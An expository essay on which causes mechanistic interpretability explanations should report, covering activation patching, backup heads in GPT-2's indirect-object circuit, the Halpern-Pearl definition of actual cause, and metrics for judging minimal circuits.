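# Which Causes Mechanistic Interpretability Explanations Should Report

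## What circuit methods find and the choice they leave open

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. They usually offer a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts and connections, as the explanation of one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. To find these parts, they disturb one part and count it as relevant if the output changes. In a large network, a great many parts can pass this kind of test, but a published circuit contains only some of them.

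Philosophers call the problem of choosing among causes "causal selection." A spark, dry timber and oxygen all make a difference to whether a house burns down, but an investigator's report will normally name the spark and treat the oxygen as background. That choice depends on some further principle about which causes are worth naming, and it is much less obvious what that principle should be for neural networks.

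### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. For each position in the text the network keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer updates by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

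h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h is the residual stream. The attention term is the sum of several attention heads that operate side by side. Each head gives weights to the current and earlier positions and moves information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. The other term is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately.

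Since every update is a sum, the final state is the original input plus everything the heads and MLPs have added. That makes a single head or MLP a natural unit for experiments. Researchers can also divide the network more coarsely, into whole layers, or more finely, into features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept a person could name. They can also intervene on the connection, or edge, between two parts without changing the parts. A "component" is any of these, or any other part of the network on which a researcher can intervene separately.

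### Activation patching

The standard experiment is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation (its numerical output) with the value the same component had in another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites the output of one component, say the MLP in layer 5, with the saved Louvre value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that MLP's output carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every other component. Because the two prompts share their grammar and topic, the experiment traces only the effects of changing the landmark.

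Patching works in two directions. Noising puts the comparison value into the original run, as in the example, and tests whether the component's original value was necessary for the output. Denoising puts the original value into the comparison run (a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run) and tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the original output. Ablation is a related but cruder method that needs no second prompt. The researcher sets the component to zero or to its average over many inputs. The value that replaces the original is called the ablation baseline.

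The two directions of patching measure different quantities. Write a for the original input and a′ for the comparison input, M(a) for the activation of component M on input a, and Y(a, M(a′)) for the output when the model runs on a while M sits at the value it has on a′. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising computes

NIE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

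and that denoising computes

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)).

The terms "natural indirect effect" (NIE) and "pure indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Usage varies, and Judea Pearl originally used "NIE" for the quantity that denoising computes. Y is usually the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris".

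Subtracting PIE from NIE gives the interaction between M and everything that bypasses M through the residual stream. This interaction is zero when M adds the same amount to the output whatever the rest of the network is doing. Heimersheim and Nanda give two simple cases in which it is not zero. In the first, the output needs both of two components, like a logical AND. Noising either component breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other remains at its comparison value. In the second, either component is enough, like a logical OR. Noising only one doesn't break the behaviour, because the other still produces it, so only denoising finds them.

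In real models, the two scores sometimes agree closely and sometimes hardly at all. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each score on five tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was as high as 0.996 for a subject-verb agreement task, where the prompts in each pair were almost identical. It fell to 0.10 for a task on choosing a later year in GPT-2 XL, an older, mid-sized language model. When the correlation is that low, two researchers who each reported the top heads from a different ranking would describe quite different sets of components, and both could truthfully say they had reported those with the largest causal effects.

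### From scores to circuits and graphs

The simplest way to turn a list of component scores into a circuit is to keep every component that scores above a threshold. Automated methods more often work on edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which starts from the whole network, patches the edges in turn and deletes those with little effect on the output. The resulting circuit can depend on the order of the search. In a toy network where two heads do the same work and either is enough to produce the output, ACDC deletes the head it reaches first and keeps the other.

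Patching every edge is slow in a large model, so attribution methods estimate the effect of each patch from gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if the activations changed slightly. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, search for a circuit by optimising a mask over the edges. Researchers typically use any of these methods to obtain a single subgraph for a behaviour, though Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted structurally different circuits for the same copying task. Researchers usually check a circuit by measuring its faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is set to baseline values.

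A circuit of this sort describes a task over a whole set of prompts, whereas an attribution graph describes how the model arrives at its output on one prompt. The method in *Circuit Tracing* begins with a replacement model, which replaces the MLPs with a transcoder, a more readable network trained to imitate them and express their work in terms of features. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the graph's nodes are the input tokens, active features and output logits, and the weight of an edge is the contribution of one node to another. To compute the weights, the researcher freezes the attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts of the model at their values on that prompt. The frozen model is linear around that input, so the contributions to a node add up. These weights are calculated for the replacement model, so a researcher who wants to claim that a feature matters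 in the original model still has to intervene there.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The most familiar circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. The model has twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be followed by "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues measured success as the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Their comparison prompts keep the form of the sentence but use three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

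Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched only the direct route from each head to the logits, a refinement called path patching. Three late heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head), had a large positive effect. They called these name mover heads because each attends strongly to "Mary" and copies the name to the output. Four earlier heads steer the name movers away from "John", and still earlier heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Two other heads push the output towards the wrong answer. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and retains 87% of the original logit difference.

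To check that they had missed nothing, Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little until then now copied the name to the output, and the circuit includes eight of them, called backup name mover heads. Patching one head at a time in the intact model would have given little reason to look for them.

The circuit contains no MLPs. The model could usually still do the task with a single MLP switched off, but without the first-layer MLP it preferred "John". Removing that MLP did far more damage than removing all three name movers, yet the explanation omits it. Most readers would probably find the omission reasonable. The first layer presumably does basic processing of each token that nearly every behaviour relies on, in which case it reveals little about indirect objects in particular.

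Some evidence supports this presumption, although none of it settles the case of GPT-2's first MLP. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that in a variety of language models, a small subgraph, mostly of early-layer nodes, can reconstruct the top of the output distribution, meaning the most likely next tokens. Sharing also extends beyond the early layers. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) present evidence that findings about specific heads in the indirect-object circuit carry over to other tasks.

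The choice of formula also changes how heads rank on this task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed both scores for all 144 heads on 1,000 prompt pairs. Name mover 9.9 ranks first by PIE, at 2.575, but only twelfth by NIE, at 0.294. All nine heads that help detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them is by PIE. The comparison prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads there gives later heads almost no usable input.

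### An example network

A network with four on/off variables and one output has the main features of this situation and is small enough to check by hand.

X is a cue in the input, present in 10% of all text. M, the main component, copies X. B is a backup and fires only if X is present and M is off. G is a general component that other behaviours also need; it is on in 95% of text, independently of X. The output is

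Y = G and (M or B).

Without intervention, M is on whenever X is, so B never fires, and Y occurs in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of text. In the run to be explained, X, G and M are on, B is off, and Y occurs. Disabling the three components one at a time gives the following results.

| Intervention | X | M | B | G | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | on | on | off | on | on |
| Disable M | on | off | on | on | on |
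| Disable B | on | on | off | on | on |
| Disable G | on | on | off | off | off |

A researcher who ran only these tests would report G alone. That result is correct, since G was necessary and neither M nor B was. But it seems to leave out part of why Y occurred on this text, because G is on for nearly every text and Y is rare. Removing the cue from the input also removes Y, so the cue must reach the output somehow, yet both components that could carry it appear to have no effect.

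Patching M against a text without the cue, in which G is still on, gives a different answer. Noising turns M off while the cue remains, B fires and Y stays on, so NIE = 1 − 1 = 0. Denoising turns M on in a text without the cue and Y comes on with it, so PIE = 1 − 0 = 1. The interaction is −1, an extreme version of what Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured for head 9.9. B and G both score zero in both directions, G because it has the same value in the two texts. For the same run, ablation therefore identifies only G, denoising identifies only M, and noising identifies no component.

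The example is simpler than any language model, where a backup usually makes up for only part of the loss. We know the example's wiring, its frequencies and the outcome of every possible intervention, so any remaining doubt about what to report cannot come from a lack of data.

### Relevance and selection

It is easy to confuse the question of which components are causally relevant with the question of which belong in the explanation. A component is causally relevant if it makes a difference to the output under some suitable intervention. Every component in the example network meets this test. G passes it directly, M passes it under denoising, and B passes it once M is off, because disabling B then removes Y. The complete table of interventions does not show which of these relevant components belong in the explanation.

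Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a network's computation graph is already the full causal graph from input to output, so a study has to decide which components to filter out. They argue that finding influential components is not enough, and that the standard for a good explanation depends on the goal of the study. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) similarly argue in *Mechanistic?* that a complete explanation of a complex causal system would burden the reader, so an explanation has to distil.

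Better measurement does not remove the need to choose which causes to report. Even a rule to report whatever has the largest effect depends on a choice of score and baseline, as head 9.9 shows. And where the ranking is clear, it can favour a component that nobody wants in the explanation, such as the first MLP in GPT-2. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ablation experiment supports a claim about the effect of that particular ablation on the tested prompts, but does not show that the behaviour has a unique location.

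Researchers who publish circuits answer the second question anyway, often in the methods section, and most clearly when they choose a cut-off. Wang and colleagues write that they "arbitrarily" kept eight backup heads, the ones that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, and that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors with balanced parentheses, accepts a circuit once it accounts for 90% of the model's performance on average. Attribution graphs need more pruning. The pipeline in *ADAG* (2026) keeps only the neurons whose attribution exceeds a chosen fraction of the target logits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) by default keeps the smallest set of features that carries 95% of the total influence, a threshold that the network itself does not determine. This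 typically reduces a graph from between 600 and 5,000 features to between 200 and 700.

Some components are never tested against a cut-off. The parentheses study searched only the attention heads and kept every MLP in the circuit by default, because a wider search would have required too much computation. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs running and named none of them. Both explanations assume the MLPs without comment, as the fire report assumes oxygen. That may well be right for the first-layer MLP in GPT-2. But the model also fails the task when all the later MLPs are switched off together, so treating those as background is harder to justify.

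The choice of comparison prompts also affects which components are found. Wang and colleagues took their baseline averages from sentences with three different names because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which is some of the information the task requires. In a simpler example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds the components that distinguish the two leaders but misses any that determine, for both prompts, that the answer is a country.

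Researchers also choose how to label components. "Name mover" describes what head 9.9 does in one kind of sentence. Wang and colleagues also observed that most of the name movers and their backups help to predict the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no names, so using that label means picking one of these heads' functions as the one that matters. In attribution graphs, researchers merge features into named groups, or supernodes; the probe-prompting pipeline ends with 30 to 50 of them. In the vision-language study, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group and name features, which saves labour but still requires a decision about which features belong together. Its pipeline ignores each feature's position and the flow of influence between features, and a pipeline that used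 them could well group the features differently.

A finished circuit combines measurements with decisions. This doesn't make the published circuits wrong, but readers need some way to judge the decisions. The interpretability literature and the philosophy of causation together suggest the six rules below. Several can be applied only after the analyst supplies a setting, meaning a comparison case (the foil), an ablation baseline, the set of inputs used to compute frequencies and averages (the reference distribution), or a purpose.

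1. Report every component that caused the output, and leave no cause in the background.
2. Report the smallest set of components that still reproduces the behaviour when everything else sits at its baseline value.
3. Report the abnormal cause, meaning the component whose state was rare or departed from a norm.
4. Report what differs between this run and a comparison case, and omit whatever the two have in common.
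5. Report the cause that serves the purpose of the explanation, for instance the one an engineer would have to repair.
6. Report the cause whose connection with the output is the most stable when circumstances change, or the most specific to that output.

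## Reporting every component that caused the output

One response to the selection problem is to report every cause, so that nobody can object that the researcher left out the wrong ones.

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill took roughly this view in *A System of Logic*, where he identifies the cause of a phenomenon with "the assemblage of its conditions". The spark is only part of the cause of a house fire, and the timber and the oxygen are parts in the same sense. David Lewis reached a similar position in 1973. On his theory, one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. Lewis knew that people pick out the abnormal cause, the one under human control, or the one that interests them, but he called this "invidious discrimination" and declined to theorise about it. He wanted to know what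 makes something a cause at all, which he thought was the prior question.

Bebb and Beebee (2024), in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call a concept of cause egalitarian if everything an effect depends on counts equally as a cause. They pair it with the claim that causation is a "natural" relation, one that holds regardless of anyone's interests. This is attractive for interpretability. Suppose one team wants to repair a model and another only wants to understand it. If both study the same output on the same prompt, an egalitarian expects them to list the same causes, and if the lists differ, at least one team has made a mistake. Under most of the other rules, two different lists could both be correct, because the causes to report depend on the foil, the norm or the purpose.

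A full list also matters in practice because a prediction can have several causes. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, look for the causes of a small network's predictions among its on/off input features, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income or high expenses. In 68.7% of their test cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause. An auditor who saw only one would not know that the others existed.

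### Whether the ordinary idea of a cause is egalitarian

People do not usually talk about causes in this even-handed way. In one case that Bebb and Beebee discuss, Jack promises to water his neighbour's plant, forgets, and the plant dies. It would have survived if either Jack or the Queen had watered it. Intuitively, though, Jack's failure was a cause of the death and the Queen's was not. If that judgement is true and reflects a competent grasp of the word "cause", then Jack's promise helped determine what caused the plant to die, and causation is not independent of human interests.

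An egalitarian could reply that the judgement is a mistake, perhaps because wanting to blame someone distorts people's sense of what caused what. Alternatively, people may believe that the Queen's failure was a cause but not say so, because mentioning it would be strange and misleading.

Bebb and Beebee think the existing experiments do not settle the matter, partly because the results depend on how the question is worded. In a 2015 study by Clarke and colleagues, participants read about a collision in which one driver had broken a traffic rule and the other had not. Only 38% agreed even slightly that the law-abiding driver was among the causes, and telling participants beforehand that the collision had many causes did not weaken the broken rule's effect on their answers. But in a study by Wesley Buckwalter, where a computer deleted some emails because two people had logged on, over 90% of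 participants chose "both" when they had that option, although only one of the two had broken a rule. An older experiment by Knobe and Fraser is harder for the egalitarian to explain, though it was very small. It asked separately what a witness ought to say in a conversation and what the witness believed, and participants still identified the rule-breaker as the cause when answering the question about belief.

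The ordinary concept of cause may not matter much for interpretability, since researchers can stipulate a technical sense of "cause" in which every relevant component counts. Woodward (2026), in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, thinks the search for a single concept is misguided in any case. He argues that people judge separately whether a factor was causally relevant and which of the relevant factors to single out. How common a factor is, or whether it breaks a rule, often affects whether people single it out but need not affect relevance.

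Woodward's main evidence comes from a standard philosophical case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Only Suzy's throw was the cause, and Woodward thinks this verdict would stay the same if Suzy threw rocks every day and Billy almost never did. He cites unpublished experiments by Cheng and colleagues that used simulated collisions. Participants rated the object that got there first at the top of the scale and the other at zero, and the frequency of each made no difference. When both factors mattered, as when lightning sets fire to dry leaves, the selected factor typically gets the higher rating, but neither rating reaches an end of the scale.

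This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Woodward also expects people to agree that the factor they did not select is a cause too, but he knows of no published test of this. Clarke and colleagues' law-abiding driver is some evidence against that prediction, because most participants would not call her a cause. Some psychologists instead posit a single process that rates irrelevant factors at zero and relevant ones to varying degrees. Still, the distinction between relevance and selection is hard to do without, because anyone who asks which of several relevant causes to report has already judged them all relevant.

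Woodward thinks that "cause" covers several questions even before selection begins, such as what total effect a factor has and what effect it has along one route. He therefore does not conclude that Lewis was right. In the example network, disabling M has no total effect on Y, because B takes over. With B frozen, the effect along the direct route from M to Y is complete. Both answers are correct, and neither depends on anyone's interests once the question is fixed. But a researcher who promises to report every cause still has to say which question the list answers.

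### How a backup hides a cause

The rock-throwing case also creates a problem for the egalitarian. The most obvious test of relevance is whether the effect would have occurred without the cause, and this test wrongly excludes Suzy's throw, since the bottle would have shattered anyway. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the effect and thereby prevents another from doing so.

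M and B in the example network are related in the same way. Patching one component at a time applies the same simple test, so disabling M seemed to show that M did nothing. Lewis's chains of dependence do not help here, because nothing lies between M and Y.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers took on this problem when they adopted counterfactual interventions as their standard of evidence. If several components are each enough to produce an output, testing them one at a time will systematically miss some or all of them. Language models seem to have a lot of this redundancy. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that later layers can compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one, a form of self-repair they called the hydra effect. The backup name movers in GPT-2 are a more specific example.

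So even a researcher who refuses to select among causes needs a theory of which components caused the output.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The best-known theory of this kind comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and Halpern revised it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The main idea is that when we change a candidate cause, we may hold some other variables still so that they cannot compensate. Take a set of variables C with actual values c. As Strobel and colleagues set out the definition, C = c is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

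- **AC1.** C really had the values c, and the outcome really occurred.
- **AC2.** There are alternative values c′ for C, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that setting C ← c′ and W ← w prevents the outcome. W can be empty.
- **AC3.** C is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of C satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The variables in W are the witness. We may hold them only at the values they had in the actual run, and this restriction largely determines which components count as causes in the example network.

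| Component | Actual state | Change | Witness | Y after the change | Cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | on | off | none needed | off | yes |
| M | on | off | B, held off | off | yes |
| B | off | on | any | on | no |

G is a cause because switching it off removes Y. M is also a cause. Switching off M alone does not remove Y, but switching it off while holding B off does, and we may hold B off because it was off in the actual run. B is not a cause, since switching it on never removes Y. We could make Y depend on B by first disabling M, but M was on in the actual run, so "M off" is not a permissible witness. The cue X is a cause for the same reason as G, though it is part of the input.

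This answer is better than the result of any one-at-a-time experiment, since none of them found both M and G. It also shows that an egalitarian does not have to report every component that could make a difference. B is causally relevant in the broad sense because it would have mattered in other circumstances, but it did nothing to produce this output.

Suppose instead that B copies X, as M does, so that both are on in the actual run. On the modified definition, neither is a cause by itself, because switching one off while holding the other at its actual value leaves Y on. The pair {M, B} is a cause, and M is only part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause on this definition. He also proves that any such part is a cause on the two earlier versions, so whether M is a cause depends on which version we adopt. Halpern knows of no convincing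 way to show that one definition is right, and thinks the best we can do is show that a definition is useful. This is a problem for egalitarians, who want a list of causes that doesn't depend on how anyone will use it.

Real networks require further choices. M can only be on or off, but an attention head's activation can take a wide range of values, and AC2 requires only that some alternative value prevents the outcome. If we allow any value at all, a large enough disturbance to almost any head will probably ruin the output, so nearly every head would count as a cause. If we allow only the values from a comparison prompt, we have chosen a foil. Bebb and Beebee illustrate the difficulty with an assassin who gives a victim 25 mg of a poison that is fatal at 20 mg or more. The dose caused the death if the alternative is no poison, but not if the only alternatives are 20 mg and 30 mg. We must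 also decide which outputs count as the same outcome. Strobel and colleagues count a prediction as the same if the network's output stays within a chosen range, which they describe as a modelling choice.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that the equations connecting the variables do not always settle what caused what, so he added information about which states are normal. If he was right, even deciding which components caused the output involves some selection, before we choose which causes to report.

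Even with all of these choices made, the search requires a great deal of computation. Each variable can belong to the candidate set, belong to the witness, or be left free, so n variables give 3ⁿ combinations. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm can handle 28 variables, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations, within three minutes because it rules out large groups of combinations together. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small would give about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations.

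### Degrees of responsibility

The definition gives only yes-or-no answers. An egalitarian who wants to convey more than a bare list can add each cause's degree of responsibility, which grades the causes without discarding any. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define it as

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the size of the smallest contingency, meaning the smallest set of other variables that we must fix before the outcome depends on the candidate. If changing the candidate is enough by itself, k is 0 and the score is 1. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. In the example network, G scores 1, M scores 1/2 because we have to hold B in place, and B scores 0. A component with ten separate backups, all of which we had to hold, would score 1/11.

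The score also depends on the convention for counting k. Chockler and colleagues rank the pixels of an image, and their contingency is a set of other pixels that we must mask, so k counts changes to the image. In the example network, M would score 1 if we counted only changes, because B is already off and holding it off changes nothing.

With the first convention, M's score of 1/2 is a useful addition to the list because it shows that another component could have produced Y. But responsibility measures redundancy, so it is a poor guide to the cause a reader would most want to know about. G outranks M, even though G is on for nearly every text and M is on only when the cue is present.

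### Holding backups still in language models

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, bring witnesses into activation patching. They patch some components and pin others further downstream to the values they had in the starting run. If M now stands for the patched components and W for the pinned ones, the noising effect becomes

NIE(M; W) = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a)).

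Pinning B off raises the noising effect of M in the example network from 0 to 1 − 0 = 1. G still scores 0, so pinning recovers only one of the two components that the Halpern-Pearl definition counts as causes. Finding G would require a comparison text in which G is off.

Pinning greatly changes the scores on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. With ordinary noising, the backup name movers score 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, the opposite of what we would expect if the name movers normally contribute most to the output. With pinning, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups still score well above zero, so they are probably not pure reserves like B.

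These pinned scores are average effects over random draws, because a researcher rarely knows in advance which components will compensate. Each draw divides the model into components to patch, downstream components to pin, and a remainder that recomputes as usual. AC2, by contrast, requires only that one suitable witness exists.

The draws also vary which components are patched together, which exposes some backups without pinning. If M and B are in the same patched set, both take their comparison values and Y disappears. But this joint effect does not show which of the two caused Y. Suppose we patch every pair drawn from M, B and G, and score each component by the average effect of the pairs that include it minus the average effect of those that do not. Without pinning, M and B both score 0.5. If we pin B whenever it is outside the patched pair, M's score rises to 1 and B's falls to −0.5.

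Scoring every possible set would take far too long in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a ranking that gradually favours the components found in high-scoring sets. They tried this with none, half or all of the eligible heads pinned, on five tasks in GPT-2 small and two newer models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored the resulting circuits on how much of the behaviour they retained, how much damage their removal did, and how specific that damage was to the task. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, though only by about half a standard deviation of the estimate. On Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores by 1.8 and 2.5 standard deviations. The default settings for all three models use no pinning. Starting with large patched sets and shrinking them during training improved every score on every model.

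Pinning puts GPT-2's heads in the expected order but produces slightly worse circuits in the same model, perhaps partly because the tests of circuit quality don't use pinning. If backup heads take over the name movers' work during a test, a ranking that places the name movers high because of that work will score poorly. If this explanation is right, the lower scores are only weak evidence against using pinning to find what caused an output, though they are stronger evidence against using it to find components whose removal would disable a behaviour.

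Pinning can also hide real causes. The heads that detect a repeated name act mainly through later heads, so pinning all the later heads would block most of the earlier heads' influence. Under AC2 we could choose a witness that leaves this route open, but an average over witnesses includes many that block it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have no explanation for why the benefit varies between models.

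Heads labeled "backup" also behave quite differently from one another. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues), the earlier paper on noising and denoising, compared each backup head's effect before and after ablating the name movers. Head 10.2 behaves much like B, and its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 hurts performance in the intact model (−0.36) but helps after the ablation (+0.24). Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, have about the same effect in both conditions, so they do not seem to be backing up the name movers.

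In the same paper, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 once the circuit is ablated. An egalitarian can still list the causes of one output in one run. But the same components may not play the same part under other conditions, so that list may poorly describe how the model performs the task in general.

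### The complete description in the weights

Even if a researcher could list every cause of an output, the list might not explain much. In one sense, a language model's weights are already a complete causal description of it, since anyone with the weights and an input can calculate every activation and the result of every intervention. But nobody would learn why GPT-2 wrote "Mary" by reading through more than a hundred million weights.

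Mueller points out that causal dependence is not always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a component can affect an intermediate step in a network without the output depending on it, so a list of the output's causes may leave out what a reader needs to understand that step.

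Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that feeds into that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's activation as the outcome and found a sensible progression from features for particular numbers, to features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Mueller also found a feature for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts in the dataset more than how the model continues a sequence. Mueller thinks some of these local dependencies belong in the explanation, but that including all of them would make the graph uninterpretable.

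An egalitarian can accept all of this, because egalitarianism is a view about which components are causes, and how many to mention is a question of presentation. Wang and colleagues could leave the first MLP out of their circuit without denying that the behaviour depended on it. This reply is consistent, but a published circuit is a presentation, and the egalitarian hasn't said how to decide which causes to leave out. The full list of causes does at least limit which components a shorter version can name as causes. In the example network, an explanation of the output could name M, G or both, but one that named B as a cause would be false, even if a reader found it useful.

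## Reporting the smallest set that reproduces the behaviour

Researchers who publish circuits mostly follow a different rule and keep the fewest components that still reproduce the behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) similarly describes circuit discovery as a search for minimal subnetworks that implement a behaviour or concept. Unlike the full list of causes, this rule has a natural stopping point, because a component belongs in the explanation only if the circuit would fail without it.

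### Faithfulness and minimality

To apply the rule, researchers measure the circuit's faithfulness, with everything outside it at baseline values. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define this as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, N is the full network, ∅ is the network with every component at its baseline value, and m measures the behaviour, usually as a logit difference. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3.5, the empty circuit by 0.5 and the proposed circuit by 2.9. Then f = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour.

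Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Two heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit push towards the wrong name, and a circuit without them may favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. Whether that is an improvement depends on the goal. Mueller and colleagues note that some researchers use faithfulness to find the parts that help with a task, while others use it to find every part with a sizeable effect, including harmful ones.

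A circuit is minimal in the strict sense if no smaller set is faithful enough. Checking every set is infeasible for GPT-2 small, which has roughly 32,500 edges, because n components form 2ⁿ sets. A practical search can guarantee local minimality, meaning that no single component can be dropped without making the circuit too unfaithful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that one kind of greedy pruning always ends at such a circuit. A much smaller circuit made of different components may still exist.

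### How a search arrives at a circuit

ACDC, the pruning method introduced earlier, works backwards from the output and deletes an edge e from the current circuit C if

KL(p_N ‖ p_C∖e) − KL(p_N ‖ p_C) < τ

Here p_N and p_C are the next-token probabilities of the full model and the circuit, and KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. The method removes an edge if doing so increases the KL divergence by less than a threshold τ. A higher τ gives a smaller but less faithful circuit. Makou and colleagues tried eleven thresholds on each of five Pythia language models. For each model, they discarded any threshold if another gave a circuit both smaller and closer to the full model, and chose from the rest. The chosen circuits kept 33% of the edges in the smallest model and under 3% in the largest.

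Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

effect ≈ (u(a′) − u(a)) · ∂m/∂v

where u(a) and u(a′) are the outputs of u on the original and comparison prompts, and ∂m/∂v is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the input of v. The researcher ranks the edges by this estimate and keeps the top k. Because a gradient describes only small changes, the estimate can be far off for large ones. A variant called EAP-IG reduces the error by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts.

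Other methods learn a mask. They give each edge a number between 0 and 1, adjust all the numbers together to preserve the behaviour while penalising their total, and then round each number to 1 to keep the edge or 0 to remove it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applied learned masks to nodes instead of edges and, at every level of performance it tested, found much smaller circuits this way than by attribution.

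### Scoring circuits of different sizes

It isn't obvious whether a circuit with 200 edges and 80% faithfulness is better than one with 500 edges and 90%. MIB avoids this question by asking each method for circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and averaging over them. If C_k is the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

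with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is the best score. To compare circuits made of different kinds of parts, MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, and counts some of a node's neurons as the corresponding fraction of those edges.

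On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, a random ranking of edges has a CMD of 0.75. EAP scores 0.03 when the ablation baseline comes from comparison prompts and 0.29 when it is an average. Patching every edge individually scores 0.02 here but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scores 0.02 or better, even though measuring each edge's effect should be more accurate than estimating it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Limited compute meant they used fewer examples for exact patching, and the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

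Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on the same benchmark. A method that combined four rankings reached a CPR of 2.43 on the GPT-2 task. Averaged over sizes, its circuits preferred the right answer more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 does, so they perform the task well but exaggerate GPT-2's behaviour. The method's CMD was 0.03, no better than that of EAP alone.

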